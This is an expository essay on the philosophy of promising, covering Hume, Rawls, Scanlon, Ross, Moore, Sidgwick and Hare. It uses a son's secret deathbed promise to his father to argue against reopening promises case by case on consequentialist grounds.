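# Promises as Practices and the Case Against Case-by-Case Exceptions

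## What a promise is and what it means to reopen one

A promise is an undertaking that one person, the promisor, gives to another, the promisee, to do or not do something. Making a promise creates a new duty for the promisor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) explains that this duty is unusual because the promisor takes it on voluntarily and owes it only to the promisee, whereas the duty not to harm people is owed to everyone and is not voluntary.

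Philosophers have long puzzled over how a few words can create a duty. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Obligation of Promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), compared promising to transubstantiation, in which certain words and an intention supposedly change the nature of a physical object. A more practical problem arises when a promisor finds, before the promise is due, that breaking it would do more good than keeping it. Hume gave an account of promising on which that discovery alone does not permit a breach. So did the American philosophers John Rawls, in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), and T. M. Scanlon, in writings from 1990 onwards. The three disagree about much else, but their accounts all conflict with the view that a promisor should weigh each promise on its merits.

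### What the promisee gains

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart wrote in 1955 that a promisee acquires a temporary authority over the promisor's will in one specific matter (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Suppose a man promises his neighbour a lift to the station on Friday. She can now insist on the lift, or she can tell him not to bother. Her consent to the promise not being kept is called release, and it ends his duty. He cannot release himself, and neither can a bystander who thinks the lift a waste of petrol. The Victorian moralist Henry Sidgwick wrote in *Methods of Ethics* that thoughtful people would commonly admit that the promisee may annul the obligation. Two centuries earlier, Thomas Hobbes had argued that a person cannot be bound to himself alone, since whoever can bind can also release.

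The promisee keeps this special position after a breach. Other people may blame the man who failed to turn up with his car, but he owes the apology to the neighbour, and her forgiveness is the one that counts. Van Roojen, in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe*, treats this as something any theory of promising has to explain.

A promisor's duty does not depend on whether she still sees a point in keeping the promise. In *The Point of Promises*, Riedener and Schwind imagine that Alice promises Brandon to be at a pub at eight, and that her private motive is to meet Omar, the bartender. Omar falls ill and stays home. Alice no longer has her own reason to go, but she must normally still go unless Brandon releases her from the promise.

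### Predictions, intentions and policies

"I will be there at eight" can express a promise, a forecast or a plan. A forecast gives the listener information, so if it turns out to be wrong, a timely correction is usually all the listener can ask for. A promisor who calls at seven to say she has changed her mind has given accurate information but has still not done what she promised. According to *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, Scanlon held that someone who has led another person to expect something may in some cases put matters right with a warning or compensation. His principle for promises, however, requires the person to do what they promised.

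Philosophers disagree about why people should want more than information from a promise. In *A Simple Theory of Promising*, Owens says that most accounts explain promising by people's interest in knowing what others will do. He argues that people often want authority over what others do, for its own sake. On this view, the neighbour gains something from the promise of a lift even if she was already certain that the man would drive her.

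A stated intention is closer to a promise than a forecast is, because the speaker controls the outcome. Sidgwick used an example to distinguish intentions from promises. A man who announces that he will give up alcohol for a year, and has a drink after a week, looks ridiculous at worst. If he had pledged to abstain, people would call him untrustworthy. Hume had similarly said that a resolution alone never imposes an obligation. A promisor also expresses a resolution, but by using the recognised form of words he risks not being trusted again if he breaks it.

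People adopt policies for themselves and can revise them on their own. A woman whose policy is to give a tenth of her income to the same hospital every year can switch without anyone's permission when she hears of another hospital that would do more with the money. If she had promised next year's tenth to the first hospital, she would need its consent to switch, even if the figures were identical.

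A speaker's words do not always determine which of these things has happened. Hume noted that a person who says "I promise" in obvious jest is not bound, while one who says it seriously with a secret reservation is. Van Roojen also points out that Scanlon's principle can apply where nobody has made a promise. An announced policy may therefore become very like a promise if its author deliberately leads particular people to count on it and knows they want the assurance.

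### How much a promise weighs

Almost everyone accepts that other considerations can sometimes justify breaking a promise. W. D. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, gave the stock example: a person who has agreed to meet a friend for some trivial purpose may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident. Ross explained that the promisor has two duties, one to keep the promise and one to relieve distress, and that the duty to relieve distress is more pressing here. He called such duties "prima facie" and apologised for the phrase, because it suggests a duty that only seems to exist. Many philosophers now call them "pro tanto" duties, meaning real considerations in favour of an act that other considerations can outweigh. The promise was still a reason to keep the appointment, and the friend can expect an explanation.

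Act consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences in the case at hand, explains the same example differently. Ross rejected this view, which he found in G. E. Moore. Moore held that an act is right when it produces more good than any other act open to the agent. An act consequentialist would also break the appointment, but because preventing the accident does more good. On this view, the promise matters only because breaking it has effects, such as disappointing the friend, damaging the promisor's reputation, and making other people less ready to rely on promises. If those effects are small, the reason to keep the promise is weak.

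Rule consequentialism holds that an act is right if it fits the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. A rule consequentialist can think that a particular breach would do good and still condemn it, because a rule that allowed such breaches would do harm. Older writers, including Rawls, speak of utilitarianism, the best-known family of consequentialist theories, so Allan (2020), in *John Rawls*, describes the 1955 essay as a defence of a strengthened rule utilitarianism. The label needs some care, because Rawls applied the test of consequences to what he called practices, activities structured by public rules that define roles, moves, penalties and defences. His two main examples were promising and legal punishment, and he suspected that practices define relatively few of the actions of moral life.

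### Three questions a promisor can ask

A promisor with second thoughts may be looking for an excuse, weighing the case on its merits, or proposing to reform the practice of promising. Rawls distinguished these three, but it is easy to move from one to another without noticing.

Anyone who has learned to make promises has also learned that some excuses let a promisor off. The plainest is release by the promisee. Sidgwick held that a promise also does not bind if it was understood to be conditional on the truth of a statement that proves false. Extreme emergency is a third excuse. The understood terms of promising already allow all three, but their limits are unclear. Sidgwick reported that people disagree about promises made before circumstances changed. Probably everyone would agree that the promisee ought to release the promisor, but if he refuses, some hold the promisor to his word and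 others think that a large enough change removes the obligation. Riedener and Schwind think that a promise can lapse along with the reason the promisor communicated in making it. On their view, if Alice has promised to meet Brandon for a drink at eight, but a curfew beginning at 8.01 means they cannot have it, she has no duty to appear. Rawls conceded that people with different upbringings will differ over which defences exist and how strictly to take them.

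Consequences can matter to this first question. Rawls accepted that a promisor may plead that keeping the promise would have had extremely severe results. But a promisor who asks the question is looking for a disaster, a deception or a purpose that has disappeared, and a somewhat better outcome elsewhere does not count.

*Should the rules of promising be different?* Someone might come to believe that promises to the dying should expire after ten years. She can argue for this change to everybody's promises, and in the meantime she can refuse to make such promises or make them only with a time limit. Even if she persuades everybody, it does not follow that a promise she made earlier, on the ordinary understanding, has expired.

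A promisor may ask whether breaking a particular promise would do more good than keeping it, with no excuse in mind beyond that comparison. Someone who later defends a breach only by saying that it was best on the whole is offering what Rawls called a general utilitarian defence.

Reopening a promise means acting on the answer to this last question. Wondering about the answer, which people can hardly help doing, does not reopen the promise. Nor does asking the promisee for release by explaining how much good the money or time could do elsewhere, because that leaves the decision to the promisee, who has the power to grant release. A promisor can, however, reopen a promise and still keep it. If he recalculates each month and performs only because the result has so far favoured performance, he has never been committed to the promisee, even though he has done what he promised.

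### The estate case

The example used throughout comes from Rawls. A son makes a promise to his dying father about the handling of the estate, and nobody else knows of it. Rawls adapted older cases, including Ross's two men dying alone together and E. F. Carritt's pair at the North Pole, and he thought the deathbed more realistic. He left the terms of the promise open and gave the son no motive for breaking it, so both must be added.

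Suppose a father asks his son to handle the estate in a certain way, the son sincerely agrees, and the father dies content. No will or contract repeats the arrangement, so the son is legally free to depart from it. He later finds a use for the money that would in fact do more good and from which he would gain nothing himself. Nothing else has gone wrong: the father did not deceive or threaten him, the arrangement harms nobody, and its purpose is as achievable as when he made the promise.

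Because the promise is secret, breaking it will not weaken anyone's confidence in promises, which is why Ross used secret promises against consequentialist explanations of the duty to keep them. The promisee's death removes the only person who could have released the son. Sidgwick counted the dead promisee as an exceptional case "of which the solution presents some difficulty", though he also observed that people ordinarily judge that promises to the dead ought to be kept. The son also has to be right about the money, since otherwise one could answer him just by pointing out his error.

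On the first of the three questions, the promisor has no recognised excuse. On the second, any views he has about how deathbed promises should work in general do not help him with this one. On the third, breaking the promise would do more good. He may therefore redirect the money only if a promisor may reopen a promise.

Some readers will feel that the father's death changes everything, since he can no longer be disappointed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this is a serious worry for theories on which breaking a promise is wrong because of the promisee's expectations. Scanlon's is one such theory. The worry matters much less for Rawls, who held that the son's promise binds like any other.

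### Three authors, and why high stakes matter

Hume argued that promises are human inventions, devised because people could not otherwise rely on one another's future help. In 1955, Rawls took promising to be a practice whose rules deny the promisor any general appeal to consequences. Scanlon, in the article "Promises and Practices" and then the book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), rejected the idea that the duty depends on a social practice. Liberman (2020) recalls Scanlon's example of strangers from different societies, on opposite banks of a river, who promise to return each other's hunting weapons without any shared convention. In his encyclopedia entry *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) contrasted accounts built on the rules of a practice with accounts like his own, on which a breach directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints. He belongs beside Hume and Rawls only because,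 on his account too, a promisor may not reopen a promise merely on finding that a breach would do more good.

None of the three thought that promises always bind. Hume accepted that a promise extorted by a robber does not bind, Rawls allowed people to defend breaking a promise on the grounds that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences, and Scanlon's principle holds only "in the absence of special justification".

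For an act consequentialist, how firmly a promise binds depends on how much good breaking it would do. In ordinary life that is seldom much, so a promisor who always weighs the consequences will mostly behave like one who never does. But if an act consequentialist believes that current decisions may affect billions of lives or the survival of humanity, as some people believe about AI, even a small chance of improving the outcome can outweigh all the good that keeping a promise to an employer or a colleague would do. Every promise that bears on that outcome then stays provisional, and the people who accepted those promises may not know this.

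## The view that each promise should be weighed on its merits

In the estate case, an act consequentialist starts with the people who would benefit from the money. If the son keeps his word, they go without something that would have done more good than the father's arrangement. Every promise kept at a net loss leaves somebody worse off in this way. The consequentialist wants to know what justifies the loss, and doesn't accept "because I promised" as an answer, since keeping the promise is what needs justifying.

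Rawls could find nobody before G. E. Moore who expressly equated being morally bound to do something with its producing the greatest possible good. Sidgwick, though, made the more patient case for judging by consequences. He asked whether "promises ought to be kept" could stand as a self-evident axiom, and thought that if any moral rule could, this one could. He then considered whether a promise binds if false statements induced it, if somebody extorted it, or if keeping it would burden the promisor far more than it would benefit the promisee. Conscientious people give different answers, and Sidgwick concluded that they had felt sure of the rule only because they had not considered such cases.

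Disagreement about borderline cases does not prove that a rule is based on consequences. But Sidgwick also argued that the exceptions people do accept have a common explanation. He pointed out that treating promises obtained by fraud as binding would encourage fraud. When circumstances have changed a great deal, breaking a promise no longer disappoints the expectations it created. When keeping a promise would harm the promisee, the usual reason for keeping it is gone. A single principle explains all these exceptions, while common sense only lists them, and this is probably the best argument for the view.

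### What a careful calculator counts

Critics often picture the act consequentialist as someone who breaks promises lightly. In the earlier example, a man promised his neighbour a lift to the station on Friday. That morning a colleague, who would benefit slightly more from the journey, asks him for a lift at the same hour. A crude calculation compares only the benefits of the two journeys.

A careful weighing includes the neighbour's disappointment, which Sidgwick counted as an evil in itself, and a greater one the more secure she had felt. It also includes the effects on her plans. She was counting on the lift and did not book a taxi, so she may miss her train, and somebody may be waiting at the other end. She will be slower to accept the man's word next time, even when accepting it would help them both, and so will anyone who hears what happened. Sidgwick thought that disappointing an expectation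 does many times more harm when people generally regard the expectation as reasonable, because the shock spreads to everyone who learns of the disappointment. For ordinary definite engagements, he found "scarcely any advantage" large enough to make up for these harms.

The last item to weigh is the damage that a breach does to the practice of promising. Commercial credit depends on promises, and people who could not rely on one another's word would each have to do everything for themselves. Some consequentialists therefore argue that a promisor must weigh this damage as well as the harm to the promisee. They hold that the practice is so valuable, and a breach so damaging to it, that keeping the promise is nearly always best, even where the immediate facts favour breaking it. This would explain why people take promises so seriously. Rawls knew of only one utilitarian who had used the argument,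 W. A. Pickard-Cambridge in 1932, but Rawls thought it fitted naturally with Moore's theory.

Moore defended promise-keeping as a means to other goods. In "Ethics in Relation to Conduct", a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he grouped it with industry and temperance as habits that help people obtain the necessities of life, in this case by making cooperation easier. Since any great good depends on those necessities, he thought people could accept the defence whatever they believed to be good in itself.

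Moore then concluded that people should never break a rule that is both generally useful and generally practised. He conceded in *Ethics in Relation to Conduct* that some breaches of such a rule would certainly have the best results, but argued that nobody can know which ones. Breaking the rule is usually harmful, so any particular breach is probably harmful too. The person tempted to make an exception knows little about its remote effects and usually wants one of the results badly. Even if the exception is right, other people will notice only what it has in common with ordinary wrongdoing, and the person who made it will find the next one easier to approve. Moore even thought it good to punish someone whose breach had been right.

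If the rule is simply "keep your promises", Moore's advice is stricter than that of Ross, who would break an appointment to prevent a serious accident. It is also stricter than Moore's own argument supports. The general probability that a breach is harmful matters most when a promisor has little other evidence, so it matters less when he can see an overturned car in front of him.

### Firm rules with consequences behind them

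The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare gave the position its most developed form. In *Moral Conflicts*, Hare (1978) imagined that he had promised his children a picnic on the river when a lifelong friend from Australia turned up for one afternoon and wanted to see the colleges. He may decide that he ought, all things considered, to show his friend round, but he will still feel that he ought not to be letting the children down. Hare thought he would be a worse man if he felt nothing.

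Hare explained this by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles absorbed from upbringing and experience, such as keeping promises and telling the truth. The principles have to be simple so that people can learn them and apply them to many situations that are only roughly alike. Someone without them would be like a driver deciding from scratch, at every moment, how to use the wheel and the brake.

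People use critical thinking to choose those principles and to settle conflicts between them. A person thinking critically looks for a judgement he could accept for every exactly similar situation, whichever position he occupied. Hare argued that this person will reach the same judgement as an act utilitarian, because only that judgement does the best overall for everyone involved.

People cannot think critically all the time. They are often in a hurry, and under stress they "cook" the calculation. A man in a tight spot easily persuades himself that a lie will do him much good and do little harm to anyone else. Hare imagined an archangel, with superhuman knowledge and no weaknesses, who would need only critical thinking, and a "prole", who would be incapable of it. Real people fall between the two. How often they should trust themselves to reason like the archangel depends on how closely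 they resemble him, and Hare did not think they could learn that from philosophy.

Hare compared the choice of principles to wearing a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5 percent, anyone who wants to avoid injury should wear one every time. It would be silly to give up the habit after reading about a driver trapped by a belt in a burning car. Hare disliked calling such principles "rules of thumb" because an engineer can depart from a rule of thumb without unease, while a well-brought-up person who breaks a promise feels compunction.

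So Hare's promisor behaves much like anyone else who takes promises seriously, but Hare holds the behaviour to a different standard. For him, the right act is whatever the archangel would judge right, and intuitive thinking helps people get close to it. This spares him the charge of "rule worship", which J. J. C. Smart brought against those who keep to a rule even when they know that breaking it would do more good.

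In the estate case the money would do more good elsewhere, so the archangel would redirect it. Hare distinguished the right act from the rational one, which is roughly the act most likely to be right, and he judged people separately from their acts. He could therefore say that a son who kept the promise because he distrusted his own calculations had acted rationally and shown good character. But the son would still have done the wrong thing. A son who accepts Hare's theory will regard his reluctance to break the promise as a safeguard against mistakes. If he becomes sure that he has made no mistake, the theory gives him no further reason to keep his word.

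The arrangement may also be less stable in daily life than Hare supposed. According to McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, everyday rules conflict much more often than Hare allowed, and people often have no ready-made rule at all, so they must frequently turn to critical thinking. Hare's own example tends to support this. Parents fairly often have to choose between a family outing and an unexpected visitor, and if each choice calls for a fresh judgement of consequences, the rule about promises does not spare many of them the calculation.

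### Ross's objections

Ross, writing decades before Hare, argued against Moore. In his example, keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good for him, breaking it would produce 1,001 units for somebody else, and everything else is equal. An encyclopedia entry, *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)*, gives a version with farmers, in which Ted has promised to help Ed with his harvest, then realises that he could do very slightly more good by helping Belinda with hers. If the right act is the one with the best results, Ted must help Belinda instead. Ross thought that hardly anyone would accept this on reflection, and that only a much larger difference could justify breaking the promise.

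Ross added a version of the case that involves only a promisor and a friend. The promisor has promised the friend a service worth 1,000 units to the friend, and finds that a different service would be worth 1,001. Ross still thought that the promisor should provide the promised service. No third party stands to lose, so the promise is the only reason to prefer that service. Ross complained that Moore's theory treats other people only as possible beneficiaries, when they may also be promisees, creditors, spouses or friends.

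A defender of Moore will say that the two totals are never that close, because keeping the promise strengthens general trust and breaking it weakens trust. Ross accepted this for the sake of argument. Suppose the effect on trust adds *x* units if the promise is kept and subtracts *y* if it is broken. Keeping it then produces 1,000 + *x* units and breaking it produces 1,001 − *y*, so keeping it is clearly better. But if the immediate benefit of breaking the promise were greater than 1,000 + *x* + *y*, breaking it would produce the larger total. Counting the effects on trust raises the benefit needed to justify breaking the promise, but the theory still decides by comparing totals. If *x* and *y* are both 50, the threshold is 1,100. At 1,101, breaking the promise produces 1,051 units overall and keeping it produces 1,050, so the promisor must break it for the sake of a single unit.

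The same reasoning defeats the suggestion that a consequentialist might treat breaking a promise as bad in itself and add that badness to the bad consequences. Any fixed amount of badness only moves the threshold again. The suggestion would have suited Moore, who did not think that pleasure was the only good.

Ross next doubted that *y* is anything like 50, because he suspected that the theory greatly exaggerates how much a single breach weakens general confidence. People break promises every day, and others go on making and accepting them. Sidgwick himself had illustrated the point. An army marching over a bridge may break it, but nobody would say that a single traveller tends to destroy it. If most breaches do the practice little or no measurable harm, that harm cannot explain why the duty to keep an ordinary promise is so strict.

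Secret promises are the extreme case for this argument, because breaking one does no harm to the practice. Ross gave the example of two dying men, one of whom has made a promise to the other. He thought that anyone who believed the duty to keep it disappeared for that reason had not considered what a promise is. Rawls considered this objection more important than the doubt about single breaches, and observed that secrecy seems to change only the promisor's risk of blame.

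### What a consequentialist can answer

One answer is that even secret breaches do harm. The son has to live with what he did, and on Moore's account he will find it easier to approve of the next breach, perhaps in a case where he is wrong about the money. Sidgwick observed that concealment also usually damages a person's habits of truthfulness. The secret may also get out. These harms may well outweigh the gain from a breach whenever that gain is small.

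But these harms fall on the son and on people he may deal with later, not on the father, to whom he made the promise. For Ross, making a promise puts the promisor in a new relation to one particular person. A long enough list of side effects might also support the verdict that the son should keep his promise, but without including that relation among the reasons.

Hare would have questioned the intuition instead. He argued that people's moral intuitions are sound because they give acceptable results in common cases. It would be strange if people stopped having them in uncommon ones. A well brought up person will therefore feel repugnance at breaking a promise even when breaking it is right. A utilitarian expects that feeling just as much as Ross does, so it does not count against utilitarianism.

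This is a good reply to cases like the two dying men, but it is weaker against the case of the son, because parents do ask things of their children in private before they die. Ross would also have refused to let a theory explain away what people think on reflection. He held that moral convictions are the data of ethics, as sense-perceptions are the data of natural science, and that only other convictions which stand up better to reflection can overturn them. He reported that he had genuinely tried to give up the belief that promises bind independently of the good they do, and had failed. Hare would answer that an upbringing can produce this kind of failure. The strength of the conviction cannot settle the point, since both men expected it to be strong.

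Hare's reply has some force against the figure of 1,001. Nobody has ever been able to tell that one action would turn out a tenth of one percent better than another, so people have had no practice in judging such cases. Anyone who claimed to have found a difference that small would deserve suspicion. Rawls also thought that the kind of case Ross imagined was unrealistic and that its force was hard to judge.

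The remaining option is to accept that the son should move the money if the facts really are as described. Sidgwick thought an act might conceivably be right if done in secret but wrong if done in public. He recognized that this was paradoxical and added that the opinion itself should be kept comparatively secret. Bernard Williams later condemned this kind of view as "Government House utilitarianism", but de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism*. They argued that secret exceptions follow from consequentialism, and that someone can accept the theory while disapproving of some of its implications.

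Sidgwick expected such exceptions to be very rare, partly because a conscientious person could seldom be sure of doing no harm on the whole. He also saw that they depend on other people thinking differently. In a society of only enlightened utilitarians, nobody could excuse an act by its rarity, because everyone in the same position would do the same. Every dying father would know that his son would move the money if he found a better use for it, so the son's promise would give him very little comfort. The son in the estate case can do more good by breaking his word only because his father believed he would not reason this way.

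### The weighing that Ross allowed

Ross himself allowed some weighing, as the broken appointment shows. He thought that keeping a promise normally comes before doing good to strangers, but that a comparatively trivial promise gives way when the good at stake is very great. Even where a promise exists, he counted an act's tendency to promote the general good as one of the main factors in deciding whether the act is right. But he denied that a promise matters only through its effects. So when other considerations outweigh the duty to keep a promise, the promisor still feels compunction and owes it to the promisee to make up for the breach somehow.

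On Ross's view, a promisor therefore has to look at the particular case too. Ross thought that no general rule could fix how much the various duties weigh. Borrowing a phrase from Aristotle, he said that the decision rests with perception, and he admitted that this kind of perception is highly fallible. When critics objected that this gave people no principle to decide by, he replied that Moore's view had the same problem, since someone choosing between knowledge and pleasure must also rely on an opinion about which is the greater good.

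On Ross's account, the son may not redirect his father's money for a slightly better result. If the money would save a great many lives and the father had asked for something minor, Ross would probably have told the son to redirect it and make it up to his father, though it is hard to see how the son could do that.

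## Hume's account of promising as a human invention

Ross thought that anyone who reflects on what a promise is will see that it binds. Hume had found this far less obvious. In *Of the Obligation of Promises*, he argued that nothing in human nature, considered apart from society, could make a promise binding, and that people invented promising because they needed it. He still held that the rules have to be inflexible, although one might expect people to set aside a useful invention whenever it stops being useful.

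### The missing act of mind

Hume set out to prove that promises would make no sense to people without conventions, "even tho' they could perceive each other's thoughts by intuition". He also aimed to show that even if such people could understand a promise, it would put them under no moral obligation.

Hume argued that if promises are natural, some act of the speaker's mind must accompany the words "I promise" and create the duty. This act cannot be resolving to do the thing, because a resolution alone binds nobody. It cannot be wanting to do it, because people make binding promises to do things they dislike, and may say so while promising. It also cannot be willing the deed, because he thought the will acts only in the present and a promise concerns the future. That leaves "the willing of that obligation, which arises from the promise". Hume granted that this matches how people talk when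 they say their own consent binds them.

Hume thought it absurd that anyone could will an obligation. On his theory of morals, people have a duty to do something when neglecting it displeases observers in a particular way. To create a duty by willing it, a promisor would therefore have to create a new feeling by willing it, which Hume thought as impossible as altering "the motions of the heavens". A man who wants everyone to disapprove if he stays at home on Friday cannot make them disapprove just by willing it.

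Hume added a separate argument in a footnote for readers who think that reason discovers morality in the relations between things. On their theory, a new obligation requires a new relation, but the only new thing is the act of will itself. The promisor would have to will a relation that depends on his willing it, and so on without end. Cohon (2006), in *Hume on Promises and the Peculiar Act of the Mind*, allows that this circle may not be vicious. If it is not, Hume's case depends on his own theory that feelings determine duties.

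The second proposition concerns motives. Hume held that an action can be a natural duty only if human nature supplies some motive for it besides the sense of duty. People would feel moved to help the miserable even if they had no duty to, and a father is inclined to look after his children. When somebody neglects these duties, others disapprove because he seems to lack an ordinary human feeling. No such feeling moves people to keep promises. Hume thought that if people stopped believing that promises bind, they would never feel inclined to keep them.

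People often keep promises from affection or self-interest, but Cohon answers that these are not motives to keep promises as such. A trustworthy woman repays a bank for which she has no feelings, and she repays a debauchee who will use the money to ruin himself, even though it would be kinder to keep it from him. The things people promise to do have nothing in common except that somebody has promised them, so no natural desire could be a desire to do all of them.

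Hume therefore called fidelity, the virtue of keeping promises, an "artificial" virtue, meaning one that depends on a convention. He did not mean that it is a sham; Cohon says it is a virtue in the way that an artificial leg is a leg.

### Two farmers and a form of words

Rules of property already let people keep what they have and exchange what is in front of them. But nobody can hand over a house twenty leagues away, and a man who sells ten bushels of corn has no particular heap in mind. Exchanging services is harder still, because one person usually has to act first.

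Hume imagined a farmer addressing his neighbour: "Your corn is ripe to-day; mine will be so to-morrow." Both would gain by working together on one field today and on the other tomorrow. But once the neighbour's corn is in, he will gain nothing by helping the farmer. He has no kindness for the farmer, and gratitude is unreliable between people who each seek their own advantage. The farmer foresees this and stays at home today. His neighbour does the same the next day, and "both of us lose our harvests for want of mutual confidence and security".

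Neither farmer is malicious, and each judges the other correctly. Hume saw no point in telling them to be less selfish, since he thought only an omnipotent being could change human nature so deeply. In his view, moralists and politicians can only show people a better way to satisfy the desires they already have.

If the farmers look beyond this harvest, each has a reason to return the other's help, even if he dislikes him, because he will need help again next year. But people also do favours for friends without expecting anything back, so they need a way to mark the dealings in which they do expect a return. According to Hume, they invented a form of words for this purpose. Anyone who uses it and then does not perform risks not being trusted again. Cohon likens this to forfeiting a security deposit. The first farmer can now safely help today, provided that his neighbour values future trust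 more than a day's rest.

Hume's account would be circular if people had first promised one another to keep their promises. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, an earlier section of the *Treatise*, Hume had already explained how a convention can arise without any promise. Two men in a boat row in time because each sees that doing so benefits him as long as the other does the same. Languages and money developed in a similar way, gradually and through experience. A convention in this sense is a shared awareness of a common interest, which people express to one another and act on.

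Hume found evidence for his theory in odd features of the rules of promising. Theologians had commonly decided that a priest who secretly withholds his intention destroys the sacrament. If promises worked like that, anyone could escape a promise by privately not meaning it, and Hume thought people had never accepted such a doctrine because it would be so inconvenient. He also compared a wounded man who promises a surgeon a fee with a man who promises money to a robber. Both men promise out of fear, but only the first has to pay. Hume thought only public interest and convenience could explain such a large difference. This example is less convincing, because someone who thinks promises bind without any convention can also point out that the robber caused the fear he exploits and the surgeon did not.

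### How moral feeling joins self-interest

Hume called self-interest "the first obligation to the performance of promises". It works well as a motive in a small community, where everybody soon hears who broke a promise to the farmer. It gives the son no reason to keep his promise in the estate case, because nobody would trust him less for breaking it.

In Hume's account, people first keep promises out of self-interest, and later "a sentiment of morals concurs with interest". He described this later stage most fully for property and wrote that the same causes produce it for promises. In a large society, people easily lose sight of the harm that their own breaches do to public order, but they still notice when other people behave unjustly. Even if the injustice does not affect them, they share the victims' uneasiness through what Hume called sympathy, by which one person comes to feel what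 another feels. Hume held that this uneasiness is the source of moral disapproval.

People then apply the same standard to themselves, because "the general rule reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". Politicians encourage the feeling by praising justice, which makes their subjects easier to govern. Parents teach it to children from infancy, and the wish for a good reputation strengthens it. Hume denied that politicians could have created the feeling from nothing, because words like "honourable" and "dishonourable" would be meaningless to people who had no moral feelings already.

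Scholars disagree about how far this feeling motivates people to keep their promises. Annette Baier took Hume's motive for keeping promises to be enlightened self-interest. Cohon argues that the moral feeling, once strengthened by upbringing, becomes a separate motive that other people approve of. Cohon's reading fits better with Hume's remark that self-interest becomes more remote as societies grow. It also explains how a son with the moral psychology Hume describes could be reluctant to break a secret promise. He has no victim to sympathise with, since nobody would suffer from the breach, but he has learned to dislike promise-breaking in general.

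The convention also removes the original puzzle about how a speaker can create a duty. Cohon (2025), in *Hume on Promising and Self-Obligation*, argues that the convention lets a person change how the community feels about an action by speaking. Before the son promised, nobody needed to mind how he handled the estate. Afterwards, anyone who learned that he had ignored his father's plan would disapprove. He could not have produced that change by silently willing it.

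Hume added that people still "feign", or imagine, an act of willing an obligation. According to Cohon, they do this because they expect every virtue to resemble kindness or parental love, which start from a natural feeling. The duty to respect other people's property is always there, and people seldom wonder where it comes from. But a promise visibly creates a new duty, so people imagine a mental event that could have created it.

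### Why not judge each case?

Hume conceded to those who judge promises by their consequences that a single act of justice is "frequently contrary to public interest". When a good man restores a great fortune to a miser or a "seditious bigot", he acts justly, "but the public is a real sufferer". He may also impoverish himself. Hume held that the benefit comes from the whole system of rules, and that people cannot have the good without the ill. He did not defend such acts by adding up hidden effects on public confidence, as Pickard-Cambridge later did for promises.

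Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) recast the part of the *Treatise* on morals. In an appendix, *Some farther Considerations with regard to Justice*, he compared the good that benevolence does to a wall, which each stone makes a little higher whatever the other builders do. A parent who saves a child has done something worthwhile even if nobody else ever behaves as well. He compared the good that comes from justice and fidelity to a vault, an arched roof in which each stone would fall if the others did not hold it up.

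The same appendix retells a story about the young Cyrus, the future king of Persia, who gave a long coat to a tall boy and a short coat to a smaller one. His governor corrected him. The coats presumably fitted better as Cyrus assigned them, but nobody could rely on keeping a coat if others were free to reassign it whenever it suited someone else better.

Hume's comparison of justice to a vault illustrates why the consequences of a single act can mislead. Keeping a promise among people who never keep theirs may achieve nothing, but the same act in a trustworthy society helps to sustain a valuable practice. Hume warned that a person who looked only at the results of each of his own acts might often break the rules of justice out of benevolence. But the comparison does not show that a single breach would destroy the practice, and Sidgwick's example of the traveller on the bridge is a reminder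 that practices survive many breaches. Someone who sees that the practice of promising is secure may reasonably ask whether it depends on his keeping a particular promise.

Hume had a better argument in the *Treatise* section *Some farther reflections concerning justice and injustice*. He imagines two men disputing an estate. The first is a rich, foolish bachelor and Hume's enemy, while the second is poor and sensible, has a large family to support and is Hume's friend. Whether Hume considers friendship or the public good, he will want the second man to have the estate, and no natural motive would make him respect the first man's title to it. If everyone settled such questions by "particular judgments" about the people and circumstances, they would produce "an infinite confusion in human society". People therefore agreed to restrain themselves by rules "unchangeable by spite and favour, and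 by particular views of private or public interest".

The words "or public interest" apply to well-meaning people as well as greedy ones. Hume says he distrusts particular judgements because people are greedy and partial. In the estate case, that reason applies to the son only if he might be deceiving himself, and the case assumes he is not.

The story of the farmers suggests another reason, though Hume did not separate it from his complaint about partiality. The first farmer needs to know whether his neighbour will come tomorrow. If the neighbour will come unless he finds something more useful to do, the first farmer has to guess what he might find and how he will weigh it. Even a perfectly benevolent neighbour who reasoned like this would give him little security. The first farmer wants a promise so that he can stop guessing, and he can stop only if the neighbour does not treat every better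 use of his day as an excuse.

This argument is strong against a rule that allows the exception but weaker against the son's single breach, which will not lead anyone to distrust promises.

Hume also denied that obligations come in degrees. A man who hires a horse for a day has as full a right to use it that day as the owner has on any other, and a person is either "entirely oblig'd to perform any action" or not obliged at all. Hume admitted that people find this hard to believe. He noted that referees accepted by both sides often split the difference, while civil judges have to find for one party and sometimes do so on frivolous grounds. For Ross, a duty has a weight, and a large enough good outweighs it. Hume's view allows no threshold at which the benefits of a breach become large enough to justify it, though it does allow conditions on whether a promise binds at all, as in the robber's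 case. He also thought that extreme emergencies suspend the rules of justice.

### The sensible knave

In *Conclusion*, the last section of the 1751 *Enquiry*, Hume describes a "sensible knave" who sees no need to add his own stone to the vault. The knave agrees that society needs honesty and is usually honest himself, but he occasionally sees that a theft or a broken promise would add considerably to his fortune without doing society much harm. He thinks the wisest man "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions".

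He has not misunderstood how conventions work. Breaking his word pays precisely because other people keep theirs and expect him to do the same.

Hume admitted that if a man thinks this reasoning needs an answer, it will be "a little difficult" to find one that convinces him. Someone who feels no revulsion at treachery has already lost a considerable motive to virtue. Honest people dislike treachery too much to be tempted by profit, and they value peace of mind and a good opinion of themselves. They also see knaves who meant to cheat only in moderation give in to a larger temptation and lose everyone's trust. In Hume's view, even a knave who is never caught has traded his character for "worthless toys and gewgaws".

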